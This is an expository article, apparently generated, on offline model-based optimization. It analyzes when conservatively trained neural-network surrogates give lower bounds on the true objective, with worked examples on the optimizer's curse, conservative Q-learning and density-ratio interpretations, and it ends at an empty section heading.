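# When conservatively trained neural networks provably underestimate the true objective: guarantees under Lipschitz and neural-tangent-kernel assumptions

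## Searching a learned model for its best input

Offline optimization searches for an input with a high value under an unknown function, using only a fixed set of past measurements of that function. The inputs may be proteins, materials or neural network architectures, and measuring a new one is usually expensive or slow. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with online optimization, in which an experimenter tests a few promising candidates, adds the results to the data and updates the model before choosing again. Without these updates, an error in the offline model remains until someone builds and measures the proposed design.

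The true objective f assigns a number f(x) to every input x, and the dataset consists of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the recorded value of f at xᵢ, possibly with measurement noise. The aim is to find an x that makes f(x) as large as possible. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies problems of this form. In one, x is a list of sixty numbers describing the body of a simulated robot called Ant, and the dataset holds 25,009 bodies, each with a score for how well the robot performs with that body. In another, x is a protein sequence and f(x) is how strongly the protein fluoresces.

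The common approach has two stages, which Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set out in general form. The designer first fits a model to the recorded pairs and then searches that model for its best input. The model, here a neural network f̂, is the surrogate, because it stands in for the true objective during the search. Fitting usually means regression by squared error: the training procedure looks for network parameters that make

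(1/N) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

as small as possible. It does so by gradient descent on the parameters. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and at every training step the procedure computes the slope of the error with respect to each parameter and moves that parameter a little way downhill. The recorded inputs stay put while the network changes.

In the second stage the roles are reversed. The network stays fixed, and the search changes the input, moving it uphill on the predicted value:

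xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ)

Here ∇f̂(xₜ) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input (sixty slopes for the robot body), and η is the step size. This is gradient ascent on inputs. Trabucco and colleagues start from the best recorded design, use η = 0.05 on problems with continuous inputs such as the robot body, and take the design after fifty steps as the answer.

### How search turns errors into overestimates

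Suppose the surrogate's errors average zero across designs. Its predictions for randomly chosen designs will then be right on average, but its prediction for the design it scores highest will be too high on average. A high prediction can come from a high true value or from a large positive error, and choosing the highest prediction favors both.

The effect is easiest to see when all candidates are equally good. Suppose n candidates all have true value 0, and the model's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each predicted value is then just the model's error, so the candidate with the largest error wins, as Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering*, and its predicted value is the maximum of n normal draws. That maximum averages 0 for one candidate, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, figures that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces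 in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* from the paper that named the effect. For a hundred draws, the table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 between the highest and lowest. By symmetry, the average maximum is half that, or about 2.51. The average grows slowly but without bound, and the large-n approximation on the same page gives about 4.85 for a million candidates.

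Neither the normal distribution nor the independence is essential. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that selecting the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average even when every single estimate is unbiased, and the proof takes a few lines. Call the candidate with the highest prediction w and the candidate that is truly best b. Since w won, f̂(w) ≥ f̂(b). Since b is truly best, f(b) ≥ f(w). Together these give

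f̂(w) − f(w) ≥ f̂(b) − f(b).

The right-hand side is the error at a candidate that does not depend on the errors, so it averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate at the winner, therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on the candidates. When three candidates have true values −1, 0 and 1 instead of three zeros, Smith and Winkler's average overestimate drops from 0.85 to 0.22, because the best candidate now often has the highest prediction. Arbuzov gives a general formula for candidates whose true values vary. The winner's average overestimate is √(V(1 − λ)) times the expected maximum of n standard normals, where V is the variance of the errors and λ is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from true quality. With V = 1, a hundred candidates and λ = 0.75, the overestimate is about 1.25, half of what it was when all candidates were equal.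 Shared errors also do less damage, since an error that raises every prediction equally cannot change the winner. This matters for neural networks, whose errors at neighboring inputs tend to be alike. A search over a million nearby inputs does not draw a million independent errors, so the figure of 4.85 standard deviations, which assumes independence, would be too pessimistic.

A more accurate network may not solve the problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. Standard evaluation with a fitted model nevertheless reported gains of around 60%. Their analysis shows that large spurious gains can appear even when the model is accurate on held-out data and the evaluation uses a separate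 sample from the one used to choose the rule. This can happen because accuracy on past data is averaged over past decisions, and the optimized rule makes different ones.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review an impossibility theorem of Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a moderate number of samples, and an algorithm with full access to one of them can minimize it efficiently. Yet no algorithm that works only from a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the true minimum. (Minimizing f is the same problem as maximizing −f.) A model with a small average error can still have large errors in the region that matters for optimization. Qian and colleagues conclude that the surrogate needs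 to be accurate only along the path that the optimizer takes.

### Why gradient ascent in many dimensions is worse

Gradient ascent can reach any input that the slopes of f̂ lead to, not just those on a list. With sixty coordinates, those slopes can be wrong in many directions.

In the flat case, where f(x) = 0 for every robot body, suppose the surrogate has learned a spurious slope of 0.1, up or down, in each of the sixty coordinates. Fifty steps with η = 0.05 move each coordinate by only 0.25, but every move raises the prediction, for a total increase of 60 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.5, while the true value stays at 0. A move of the same total length in a random direction would typically change the prediction by about 0.19, because most of the contributions would cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why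 image classifiers fail on imperceptibly altered pictures. If each coordinate may change by a fixed small amount, the possible change in a linear model's output grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Another problem in Trabucco and colleagues' collection has 5,126 coordinates, the weights of a robot's controller, so the same slope and move per coordinate would raise the prediction by about 128.

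Training can remove spurious slopes only where it has data to contradict them. A box in sixty dimensions has 2⁶⁰ corners, more than 10¹⁸, and 25,009 designs cannot come near most of them. The data often cover even less than their number suggests, because valid designs lie on what Trabucco and colleagues describe as a thin manifold, a lower-dimensional sheet inside the full space. For example, let the true objective be f(x) = x₁ − x₂², and let every recorded design have x₂ = 0, so that the recorded values are just x₁. Fit the linear surrogate f̂(x) = a·x₁ + c·x₂ by gradient descent on the squared error. This drives the error to zero with a = 1, but c stays at its random starting value, say 1, because the slope of the error with respect to c is proportional to x₂, which is zero at every data point. The surrogate would also fit any number of further test designs from the same sheet perfectly.

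A search that starts at the origin adds 0.05 to both coordinates at each step. After fifty steps it reaches (2.5, 2.5), where the surrogate predicts 5. The true value there is 2.5 − 6.25 = −3.75, which is worse than the 0 at the starting point. If c had started at −1, the search would have gone to (2.5, −2.5) and the prediction would again have been 5. The sign of the error makes no difference because gradient ascent moves in whichever direction the prediction rises, so an error that looks neutral in the model becomes an overestimate at the input the search returns.

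The surrogate's output gives no sign of this, because an ordinary network returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the standard method. The errors also compound, since a wrong slope at one step determines where the next slope is computed. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes this as error propagation away from the dataset. Kim and colleagues call the outcome objective hacking, after reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also happens with the robot body, where the designs that plain gradient ascent found scored worse than the best design already in the dataset.

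One way to limit the damage is to limit how steep the surrogate can be. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Equivalently, it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, which is how *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) defines it. Write L for the constant of the true objective and L̂ for that of the surrogate. In the two-coordinate example with c = 1, L̂ is √2, about 1.41. The true objective gets steeper as x₂ grows and has no finite constant over the whole plane, but within the strip where x₂ lies between −2.5 and 2.5 its constant is √26, about 5.1. So the surrogate was much the gentler function of the two, and it still overestimated the final design by 8.75. A Lipschitz constant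 limits how far a prediction can rise over a given distance. Whether the prediction ends up above or below the truth is a separate matter.

### Conservative training

Conservative training addresses the direction of the error by running the search during training and lowering the predictions where it ends up. At each training step, the procedure runs a fixed number of gradient-ascent steps on the current network from each of several recorded designs. The end points are called ascent points, and μ is their distribution. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to keep the squared error on the recorded pairs small, lower the average prediction over μ, and raise the average prediction over the recorded designs. The average of f̂ over μ is the mean prediction at the end points of ascents from many recorded designs. Because the adjustment changes the network, the next round of ascent may end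 somewhere else, so the procedure computes new ascent points at each step.

Trabucco and colleagues note that without the term that raises predictions at recorded designs, the penalty could make the surrogate systematically underestimate even where the data are good. The penalty weight α sets how strongly the penalty counts against the squared error. The overestimates remain if α is too small, and the final search never leaves the dataset if it is too large. The final search uses the same number of steps as the ascent during training, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

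One of the method's two precursors is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used an image classifier's own gradient to alter inputs so that it would misclassify them, then trained it on those inputs. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random alterations of similar size gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two control experiments. This is a good argument for penalizing the points that gradient ascent finds rather than arbitrary points outside the data. But the analogy is incomplete, because the trainer knows the correct label for an altered image, since a slightly altered 3 is still a 3. The true value at a point found by gradient ascent is unknown, so the trainer has no target and can only push the prediction down.

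The idea of lowering a model's predictions came from offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the help of a function that predicts the total future reward of each action in each situation. An offline agent learns only from recorded behavior, so it can't discover an overestimate by trying the action, and its policy drifts toward unrecorded actions with erroneously high predictions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty that lowers the predictions for actions the policy favors and raises them for recorded actions. They proved that with a large enough penalty weight, the predicted value of the policy is, with high probability, at most its true value. A year later, Trabucco and colleagues adapted the penalty and the style of proof to offline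 optimization, with gradient ascent in place of the policy.

A guarantee of this kind would be valuable because the designer cannot check the surrogate at the inputs the search selects without new measurements, which offline optimization rules out. Its assumptions also deserve scrutiny. Lyu and colleagues relate part of the error in offline optimization to the distance between the data and the near-optimal designs, and they describe a regime in which no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. We therefore need to know when a conservatively trained network provably underestimates the true objective at the inputs the search selects.

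## What it means for a model to be a lower bound

Calling a conservatively trained surrogate a lower bound can mean four things, because it doesn't specify where the surrogate is low or what it is low compared with. We write f̂₀ for the network that the same training would produce without the penalty (α = 0).

| | At every input x in a region | On average over the ascent points |
|---|---|---|
| Below the model trained without the penalty | f̂(x) ≤ f̂₀(x) | average of f̂ ≤ average of f̂₀ |
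| Below the true objective | f̂(x) ≤ f(x) | average of f̂ ≤ average of f |

Ideally, a designer would have a pointwise lower bound on the true objective, meaning that f̂(x) ≤ f(x) at every input the search can reach. This implies the expected lower bound, since averaging preserves an inequality, but the converse does not hold. A comparison with f̂₀ implies nothing about f without a limit on how far f̂₀ can exceed f.

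### Two theorems from conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues proved one pointwise bound and one expected bound for conservative Q-learning, so the method illustrates the difference between the two. A policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). In the recorded behavior, the frequency of action a in state s is π_β(a|s). The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following π, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy's value V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that π chooses.

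Ordinary training fits an estimate Q̂ by squared error to a target, the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The simpler version of conservative Q-learning adds a penalty, α times the average of Q̂ over actions drawn from some distribution μ. Suppose Q̂ is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Each entry then minimizes

α·μ·Q̂ + ½·π_β·(Q̂ − target)²,

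and setting the derivative to zero gives Q̂ = target − α·μ/π_β. The penalty lowers every entry to which μ gives any weight, and it lowers an entry most where μ is large and the data are thin.

Each target contains the estimate for the next state, so the reductions accumulate over time. Write S[g] for the discounted total of a quantity g from the present step onward. Theorem 3.1 is the pointwise result: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every state in the data and every action,

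Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q(s,a) − α·S[μ/π_β](s,a) + S[e](s,a).

The last term covers sampling error. Here e = C·R_max/((1 − γ)√n), where R_max bounds the size of any reward, n is the number of times the state and action appear together in the data, and C depends on the noise and on δ. If α is large enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one, Q̂ lies below Q everywhere. With no sampling error, any α > 0 is enough. The theorem requires that μ give weight only to actions that occur in the data, because the formula divides by π_β.

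The full method also raises the average of Q̂ over the recorded actions, with the same weight α. The same calculation now gives Q̂ = target − α·(μ/π_β − 1). Where μ is smaller than π_β, the bracket is negative and the estimate goes up, so the pointwise bound is lost. Theorem 3.2 recovers a bound on the average when μ is the policy itself:

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α·S[χ²](s) + S[e](s),

where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s,a) under π, χ² is the average of π/π_β − 1 under π, and n in the error term now counts visits to the state. This average is the chi-square divergence between the policy and the recorded behavior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree.

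A case with one state, one decision and no sampling error shows what happens to individual actions. Let both actions be worth 5, let the data contain them with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, and let the policy choose them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The ratios π/π_β are 0.25 and 4. With α = 1 the estimates are:

| | Recorded often | Recorded rarely | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
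| Penalty only | 4.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Penalty plus raising term | 5.75 | 2 | 2.75 |

At equal α, the raising term brings the policy's estimated value closer to the true value by exactly α, or by α/(1 − γ) when decisions continue indefinitely. However, it also causes an overestimate of 0.75 at the action best covered by the data. The benefit is clearest when the policy copies the recorded behavior. The penalty alone would still subtract α from every action's value, even though the data cover this policy as well as they could cover any, while the full method would subtract nothing.

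Requiring a bound at every action also makes the estimates more pessimistic. Suppose sampling error could inflate each estimate in the example by up to 0.5. To offset that error at the frequently recorded action, the penalty-only version requires 0.25α ≥ 0.5, so α must be at least 2, which lowers the other action's estimate by at least 8. An average bound with the raising term requires only 2.25α ≥ 0.5, so α must be at least about 0.22.

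Kumar and colleagues measured the trade-off on three datasets from a simulated one-legged robot. The penalty-only version underestimated the policy's actual return by 151, 23 and 157. The full version, in a variant that penalizes a soft maximum over actions, underestimated it by 43, 11 and 7. They also proved that the raising term must use the distribution of recorded behavior, because for any other distribution there is some policy for which the lower bound can fail.

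### Below the unpenalized model or below the truth

With a tabular model and unlimited data, ordinary training finds the true values, so anything below its estimate is also below the truth. A network fitted to finitely many designs can overestimate the true values, so lowering its predictions doesn't guarantee a lower bound. Suppose f̂₀, the network trained without the penalty, predicts 12 for a design whose true value is 7. If the penalty lowers the prediction to 9, the surrogate still overestimates by 2.

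The published proofs for networks use this weaker comparison. To extend their result to linear models and neural networks, Kumar and colleagues first compare the penalized estimate with the unpenalized one, then choose α large enough to cover the remaining error. Trabucco and colleagues take the same approach for offline optimization. They compare each training step with the step that regression alone would have taken, and argue that the penalty lowers the average prediction over the ascent points. The conclusion about the true objective then depends on α being "sufficiently large".

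The α needed depends on how much f̂₀ overestimates at the ascent points. In reinforcement learning, the worst case can be bounded because discounted rewards of at most R_max cannot add up to more than R_max/(1 − γ). Kumar and colleagues use a limit of this kind to choose a safe α, and they suggest clipping any estimate outside the possible range. In offline optimization, a designer may know a similar limit, for example that a score cannot exceed 1, but the resulting α could be far larger than necessary. Without such a limit, the required α depends on an error that cannot be measured from the fixed dataset.

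### Why an average bound does not protect the chosen design

Suppose the search can choose among three ascent points, each with a true value of 10, and the surrogate's errors are −3, −3 and +2. The predictions are 7, 7 and 12, and their average is 8.67, which is below 10. But the search returns the design with prediction 12, which is 2 too high. With more points, the average error can be negative despite a much larger overestimate. If 9,999 predictions are 2 too low and one is 9,998 too high, the average error is −1.

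This is the selection effect of the optimizer's curse, except that the surrogate is now too low on average. In the earlier example of a hundred equally good candidates, the winner's prediction was 2.51 too high on average. Lowering every prediction by 1 more than suffices to make the surrogate an expected lower bound, but the winner's prediction is still 1.51 too high on average.

An average is more appropriate in reinforcement learning, where the agent draws its actions from the policy and collects the average. Even there, the bound applies only to the policy used in the penalty, and the agent then changes its policy in response to the estimates. In the example with two actions, the full method's estimates of 5.75 and 2 favor the frequently recorded action. If the agent chooses that action with probability q, the estimated value is 5.75q + 2(1 − q), which stays at or below the true value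 of 5 only while q ≤ 0.8. The policy started at q = 0.2, so the agent can shift at most 0.6 of its probability before the bound fails. Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 gives a general condition of this kind, which here allows a shift of 0.56. To keep the policy from shifting too far, they train it with a smaller step size than the Q-function. A designer who builds only the top-scoring design makes the most abrupt change possible, from a spread of ascent points to a single one.

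Trabucco and colleagues write in their introduction that their models "never overestimate" at unfamiliar inputs close to the data. That describes a pointwise bound, but their 2021 theorem bounds an average, and a broader one than Theorem 3.2 does. Theorem 3.2 holds separately in every state, and in the analogy between the two methods a state corresponds to a recorded design from which an ascent starts. A separate bound for each starting design would come close to covering the final design, but the 2021 theorem averages over the starting designs as well.

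For the design that the final search returns, they remark that the bound holds with an additional offset, which depends on L̂ and on the distance to the other ascent points. They do not write the offset out, but it follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. Call the returned design w. For any ascent point x,

f̂(w) ≤ f̂(x) + L̂·‖w − x‖ and f(x) ≤ f(w) + L·‖w − x‖.

Adding these and averaging over the ascent points gives

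f̂(w) − f(w) ≤ (average of f̂ − f over μ) + (L + L̂)·d,

where d is the average distance from w to the ascent points. The constant L of the true objective enters because the comparison is with the true value of w itself. Comparing f̂(w) with the average true value of the ascent points would need only L̂.

In the example with errors −3, −3 and +2, let the overestimated point lie at distance 1 from each of the others, and let L + L̂ = 5. The average error is −4/3 and the average distance d to the overestimated point (counting the point itself) is 2/3, so the inequality allows an error of up to −4/3 + 10/3 = 2 there. This equals the actual error, so the inequality can hold with equality. An expected lower bound therefore guarantees that the model does not overestimate the final design only if the average underestimate is at least (L + L̂)·d, which is a much stronger requirement than an average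 error of zero or less.

### What a valid bound is worth

If a surrogate is a pointwise lower bound, the true value of any design is at least its predicted value. If the best recorded design scored 6 and the surrogate predicts 7 for a new one, building the new one is a safe improvement. Kumar and colleagues conclude similarly that the final policy attains at least its estimated value.

The floor also limits how much the designer can lose by trusting the search. Let w be the input with the highest prediction and b the input that is truly best. The bound gives f(w) ≥ f̂(w), and since w won the search, f̂(w) ≥ f̂(b). Therefore

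f(b) − f(w) ≤ f(b) − f̂(b).

The loss from choosing w instead of b is at most the surrogate's underestimate at b. Underestimates at other designs don't affect this bound, so a surrogate can greatly underestimate poor designs and still lead to an excellent one. If the surrogate is a lower bound only in expectation, this argument fails because f̂(w) may exceed f(w).

A surrogate can be a valid lower bound and still be useless. For example, a surrogate that predicts −1000 everywhere is a valid lower bound for any objective that never falls below −1000, but its gradient is zero, so the search never leaves its starting point, and the bound gives the designer no new information. The surrogate f(x) − 1000 is just as valid, and it would lead the search to the best design because it ranks designs in the same order as f, although its predictions would not assure the designer of this.

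Conservative training can make the estimates rank actions in the wrong order. In the example with two actions, if the true value of the rarely recorded action is 7 instead of 5, the full method estimates 5.75 for the action worth 5 and 4 for the action worth 7. The policy's estimated value, 4.35, is still below its true value of 6.6, but an agent that followed the estimates would choose the worse action. Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 shows that this bias toward recorded actions is systematic, since with a large enough α their estimated advantage over penalized actions exceeds the true advantage. This helps an agent avoid bad unfamiliar actions, but it also makes the agent less likely to choose good ones.

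### Correct ranking as an alternative goal

Lyu and colleagues argue that offline optimization should aim for correct ranking from the start. They call a design near-optimal if its true value is within ε of the maximum. Their ranking error is the probability that a surrogate h scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse design. A method that trains on pairs of recorded designs and penalizes each pair h misorders targets this error directly.

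Their Theorem 5 bounds the ranking error after training on m designs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(share of recorded pairs in the wrong order) + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) + Δ,

where R measures how flexible the class of surrogates is and Δ is the largest difference, over all surrogates in the class, between the error on the pairs that matter and the error on pairs from the training distribution. The theorem assumes only that the loss on a pair lies between 0 and 1. For a surrogate trained by regression, Theorem 7 gives instead

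(8/γ²) · (mean squared error + 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))),

where R now refers to the squared-error loss and γ (no longer a discount factor) is a gap in true value that separates every near-optimal design from every worse one. The idea behind the factor is that a surrogate can reverse two designs whose values differ by γ only if it is wrong by at least γ/2 about one of them. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.037. If γ = 0.1, the factor of 800 turns this into 29, which is no limit at all on a probability.

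The theorems do not establish Lyu and colleagues' conclusion from this comparison that ranking provably outperforms regression when γ is small and the shift between the distributions is moderate. Both theorems give upper bounds on error, and a looser bound for one method does not show that its error is larger. The bounds also rest on different assumptions. The regression bound has no term like Δ because its proof treats the data as if half of them came from the near-optimal designs, which offline datasets tend to lack. The regression bound also does not apply if the objective is continuous and designs on both sides of the threshold can have values arbitrarily close to it, because then no positive γ exists.

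The experimental case for ranking is somewhat better. Lyu and colleagues trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a two-dimensional test problem with three peaks. Their ranking method recovered all three peaks, but regression did not. Across five design problems, the ranking method had the best average rank of seven methods, 1.6, compared with 2.6 for an earlier ranking method, though the two nearly tied on the robot body Ant (0.941 and 0.940). Each score is the true value of the best of 128 proposed designs, so the scores measure how well a method finds good designs, not whether its predictions were too high.

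A ranking surrogate cannot provide a lower bound, because adding 1000 to all its predictions leaves every pair in the same order. Lyu and colleagues rescale the outputs after training to give the search a sensible step size. A small ranking error also doesn't prevent the selection effect. If the surrogate ranks one poor design out of a thousand above all the near-optimal ones and orders every other pair correctly, its ranking error is 0.1%, but an exhaustive search returns the poor design.

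They also claim in their abstract that in some regime no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. If this were true as stated, no lower-bound guarantee could hold in that regime. They base the claim on Corollary 10, which replaces Δ with a multiple of several distances, including the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the data. This is again an upper limit on the ranking error. It grows with that distance, but the error can be small even when the limit is large. The limit also depends on the diameter of the dataset, so it can exceed 1 even when the near-optimal designs are among the recorded ones. On the Branin function the ranking error did rise with distance from the data, which is evidence that the problem gets harder but does not show that every method must fail.

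The constant surrogate is a counterexample to the claim. It never overestimates, yet its ranking error is 100% because ties count as errors. The surrogate f(x) + 1000 has zero ranking error but overestimates everywhere. Ranking and underestimation are therefore independent, and limiting one does not limit the other. If the designer knows L, subtracting L times the distance from a noise-free recorded value also gives a valid lower bound, however far away the best design is.

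Qian and colleagues collect several impossibility theorems by Balkanski and co-authors. One concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible. A simple greedy method with full access to the objective achieves at least 63% of the maximum, and a learner can predict the objective well from samples. But no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the maximum from polynomially many samples, because the best solution depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping that matters. The earlier impossibility result for convex functions, with its unavoidable gap of about 1/2, holds even if the functions are Lipschitz and strongly convex.

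These theorems limit how good the returned design can be. They allow a valid lower bound on its value, but they limit how tight that bound can be. When the convex problem is restated as maximization, its values lie between −1 and 0, so the constant −1 is a valid lower bound. If some method could always produce, from polynomially many samples, a pointwise lower bound within 0.4 of the truth at the best design, then by the inequality f(b) − f(w) ≤ f(b) − f̂(b), maximizing that bound would give a design within 0.4 of the best. The theorem rules this out for large problems. So for some functions in this class, any pointwise lower bound that such a method can guarantee must be more than 0.4 too low at the best design, which is almost half the range.

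## The conservative training objective and the smoothed data density

In the form that Trabucco and colleagues analyze, conservative training minimizes the penalty plus the regression error:

α·(E_μ[f̂] − E_D̄[f̂]) + ½·E_D̄[(f̂ − y)²].

Here E_μ[f̂] is the average prediction over the ascent points, and E_D̄[f̂] is the average prediction over the smoothed data density D̄, the distribution obtained by adding Gaussian noise to each recorded input. The label y(x) is the regression target at x.

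Adding the same constant to every prediction leaves the bracket unchanged, so the penalty acts only on the difference between the two averages, and the regression error determines the overall level of the predictions. The factor ½ simplifies the derivative, but it also changes the effect of a given α. Trabucco and colleagues' pseudocode omits the factor, which doubles the weight of the regression error, so the same α has half the effect there.

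The penalty weight α has the same units as the objective. If the recorded values change from kilograms to grams, α must grow a thousandfold to have the same effect. This is why Trabucco and colleagues found no single α that suited many problems and let the training procedure adjust it.

### The exact minimizer

Suppose f̂ can be any function, so that its value at one input does not restrict its value at another, and suppose μ stays fixed while f̂ changes. A real network satisfies neither condition, but this case has an exact solution that shows what the objective rewards. The derivation applies to designs the method that Kumar and colleagues used for a table of actions. Trabucco and colleagues do not give this derivation or the consequences and numerical examples below.

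Written as an integral over inputs, the objective is

∫ { α·[μ(x) − D̄(x)]·f̂(x) + ½·D̄(x)·[f̂(x) − y(x)]² } dx.

Each input contributes its own term, so we can choose f̂(x) separately for each x. The derivative of the term with respect to f̂(x) is zero when

α·[μ(x) − D̄(x)] + D̄(x)·[f̂(x) − y(x)] = 0.

Dividing by D̄(x), and writing r(x) = μ(x)/D̄(x) for the density ratio, gives

f̂*(x) = y(x) − α·(r(x) − 1).

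This is a minimum because the second derivative, D̄(x), is positive. The penalty lowers a prediction in proportion to how much more likely the input is among ascent points than among the smoothed data.

Averaging over the ascent points gives

E_μ[f̂*] = E_μ[y] − α·(E_μ[r] − 1).

The last bracket is the chi-square divergence between μ and D̄, written χ² below. Because r averages 1 over D̄, χ² equals the average of (r − 1)² over D̄ and so cannot be negative. If the labels are the true values, the average prediction over the ascent points is therefore exactly αχ² below the average true value, and any positive α gives an expected lower bound.

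The average prediction over the data still equals the average label, E_D̄[f̂*] = E_D̄[y], again because r averages 1 under D̄. As with the table of actions, the prediction exceeds the label wherever r is below 1, but by at most α, since r cannot be negative. There is no corresponding limit on how far the prediction can fall below the label.

As an example, suppose every design falls into one of two cells, A or B. A data point falls in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.1, while an ascent point falls in A with probability 0.2 and in B with probability 0.8. The true value is 1 in A and 0.5 in B, and α = 0.5.

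| | Cell A | Cell B | Average over data | Average over ascent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio r | 0.22 | 8 | 1 | 6.44 |
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Exact minimizer f̂* | 1.39 | −3.0 | 0.95 | −2.12 |

The divergence is 6.44 − 1 = 5.44. Half of that is 2.72, which is the gap between 0.6 and −2.12. The surrogate is far too low in cell B and 0.39 too high in cell A.

With a smaller shift, the average bound can hold even though the surrogate overestimates the objective at most ascent points. If the data stay the same and the ascent points fall in cells A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the density ratios are 0.89 and 2, so the surrogate is too high by 0.11α in cell A and too low by α in cell B. Averaged over the ascent points, the surrogate is still too low by 0.11α, but 80% of the points lie in cell A, where it is too high.

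### Conservative training as density-ratio estimation

Completing the square shows that the whole objective is an ordinary regression in disguise. Up to a constant that does not depend on f̂, it equals

½·E_D̄[(f̂ − f̂*)²].

Conservative training therefore fits the network to the altered labels y(x) − α(r(x) − 1) without computing r. If the network cannot represent f̂* exactly and training finds the best parameters, the result is the function closest to f̂*, among those the network can represent, in average squared distance over the smoothed data.

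Statisticians use the same technique to estimate density ratios. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) describes least-squares importance fitting, in which a model g learns the ratio of two densities by minimizing half the average of g² over one distribution minus the average of g over the other. Substituting f̂ = y − α(g − 1) into the conservative objective gives this expression multiplied by α², plus a constant, so the penalized part of the network estimates r.

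An alternative is to estimate μ and D̄ separately and divide. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) warns that the division magnifies the errors in both estimates. Trabucco and colleagues' method needs no separate model of where valid designs lie, which they present as an advantage, but its surrogate therefore mixes that information into its predictions of value. A prediction of 3 can mean a design worth 3 in a region the data covers well, or a design worth 10 that is rare in the data and common among ascent points, and the prediction alone does not distinguish them.

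Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, reached a similar conclusion starting from energy-based models. An energy-based model turns a function into a probability distribution by making the probability of x proportional to exp(f̂(x)). Contrastive divergence trains such a model by raising f̂ at real data and lowering it at samples produced by a short random search that starts from the data. The conservative penalty does the same, except that its search is not random. In their reading, α sets how the network's capacity is divided between describing where the data lie and predicting values. With a very large α, the network describes the data well but predicts values badly.

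They tested this on data arranged in a two-dimensional spiral, where the best designs were the points on the spiral nearest its center. Even with a random search in place of plain gradient ascent, they had difficulty choosing an α that kept the generated designs both on the spiral and near the center. Using one network for the data distribution and another for the values worked better. This is a very small test, but the formula for f̂* gives reason to expect the difficulty, since a single function has to represent both the value and the density ratio.

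### What changes when the ascent points move

The exact minimizer is derived for a fixed μ, but lowering the predictions at the ascent points changes where the next search ends up. In the two-cell example, the minimizer is 1.39 in cell A and −3.0 in cell B, so A looks better. If the search then puts every ascent point in A, the density ratios become 1.11 in A and 0 in B, and the new minimizer is 0.94 in A and 1.0 in B. Cell B looks better again, although its true value is only 0.5. Alternating between searching and minimizing would move the ascent points back and forth between the cells indefinitely.

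With small training steps, the predictions instead approach a balance at 0.95 for both cells, with 99% of the ascent points in A and 1% in B. The average true value over these points is 0.995, so the expected lower bound holds, but only by 0.045. In cell B, the surrogate overestimates the true value by 0.45.

Raising α above 0.45 reduces this surrogate's average underestimate. At the balance, the predictions stay at 0.95, while the ascent points spread out to resemble the data more closely. The divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/α², so the average underestimate, αχ², is 0.0225/α. It falls from 0.045 at α = 0.5 to 0.0045 at α = 5. Trabucco and colleagues write that a larger α makes the model more conservative at the points gradient ascent finds. This holds for the exact minimizer when μ is fixed, but it can fail when the search is free to respond.

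The search in this example finds the highest prediction anywhere, which fifty gradient steps from a recorded design usually can't do. Kumar and colleagues describe their own method similarly, as a minimization over the model combined with a maximization over μ, but they add a term that weakens the effect by keeping μ from concentrating entirely on the highest prediction. The underestimate αχ² still depends on where the ascent points end up after training, so a designer can't calculate it from α and the initial ascent points.

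### Why the data need smoothing

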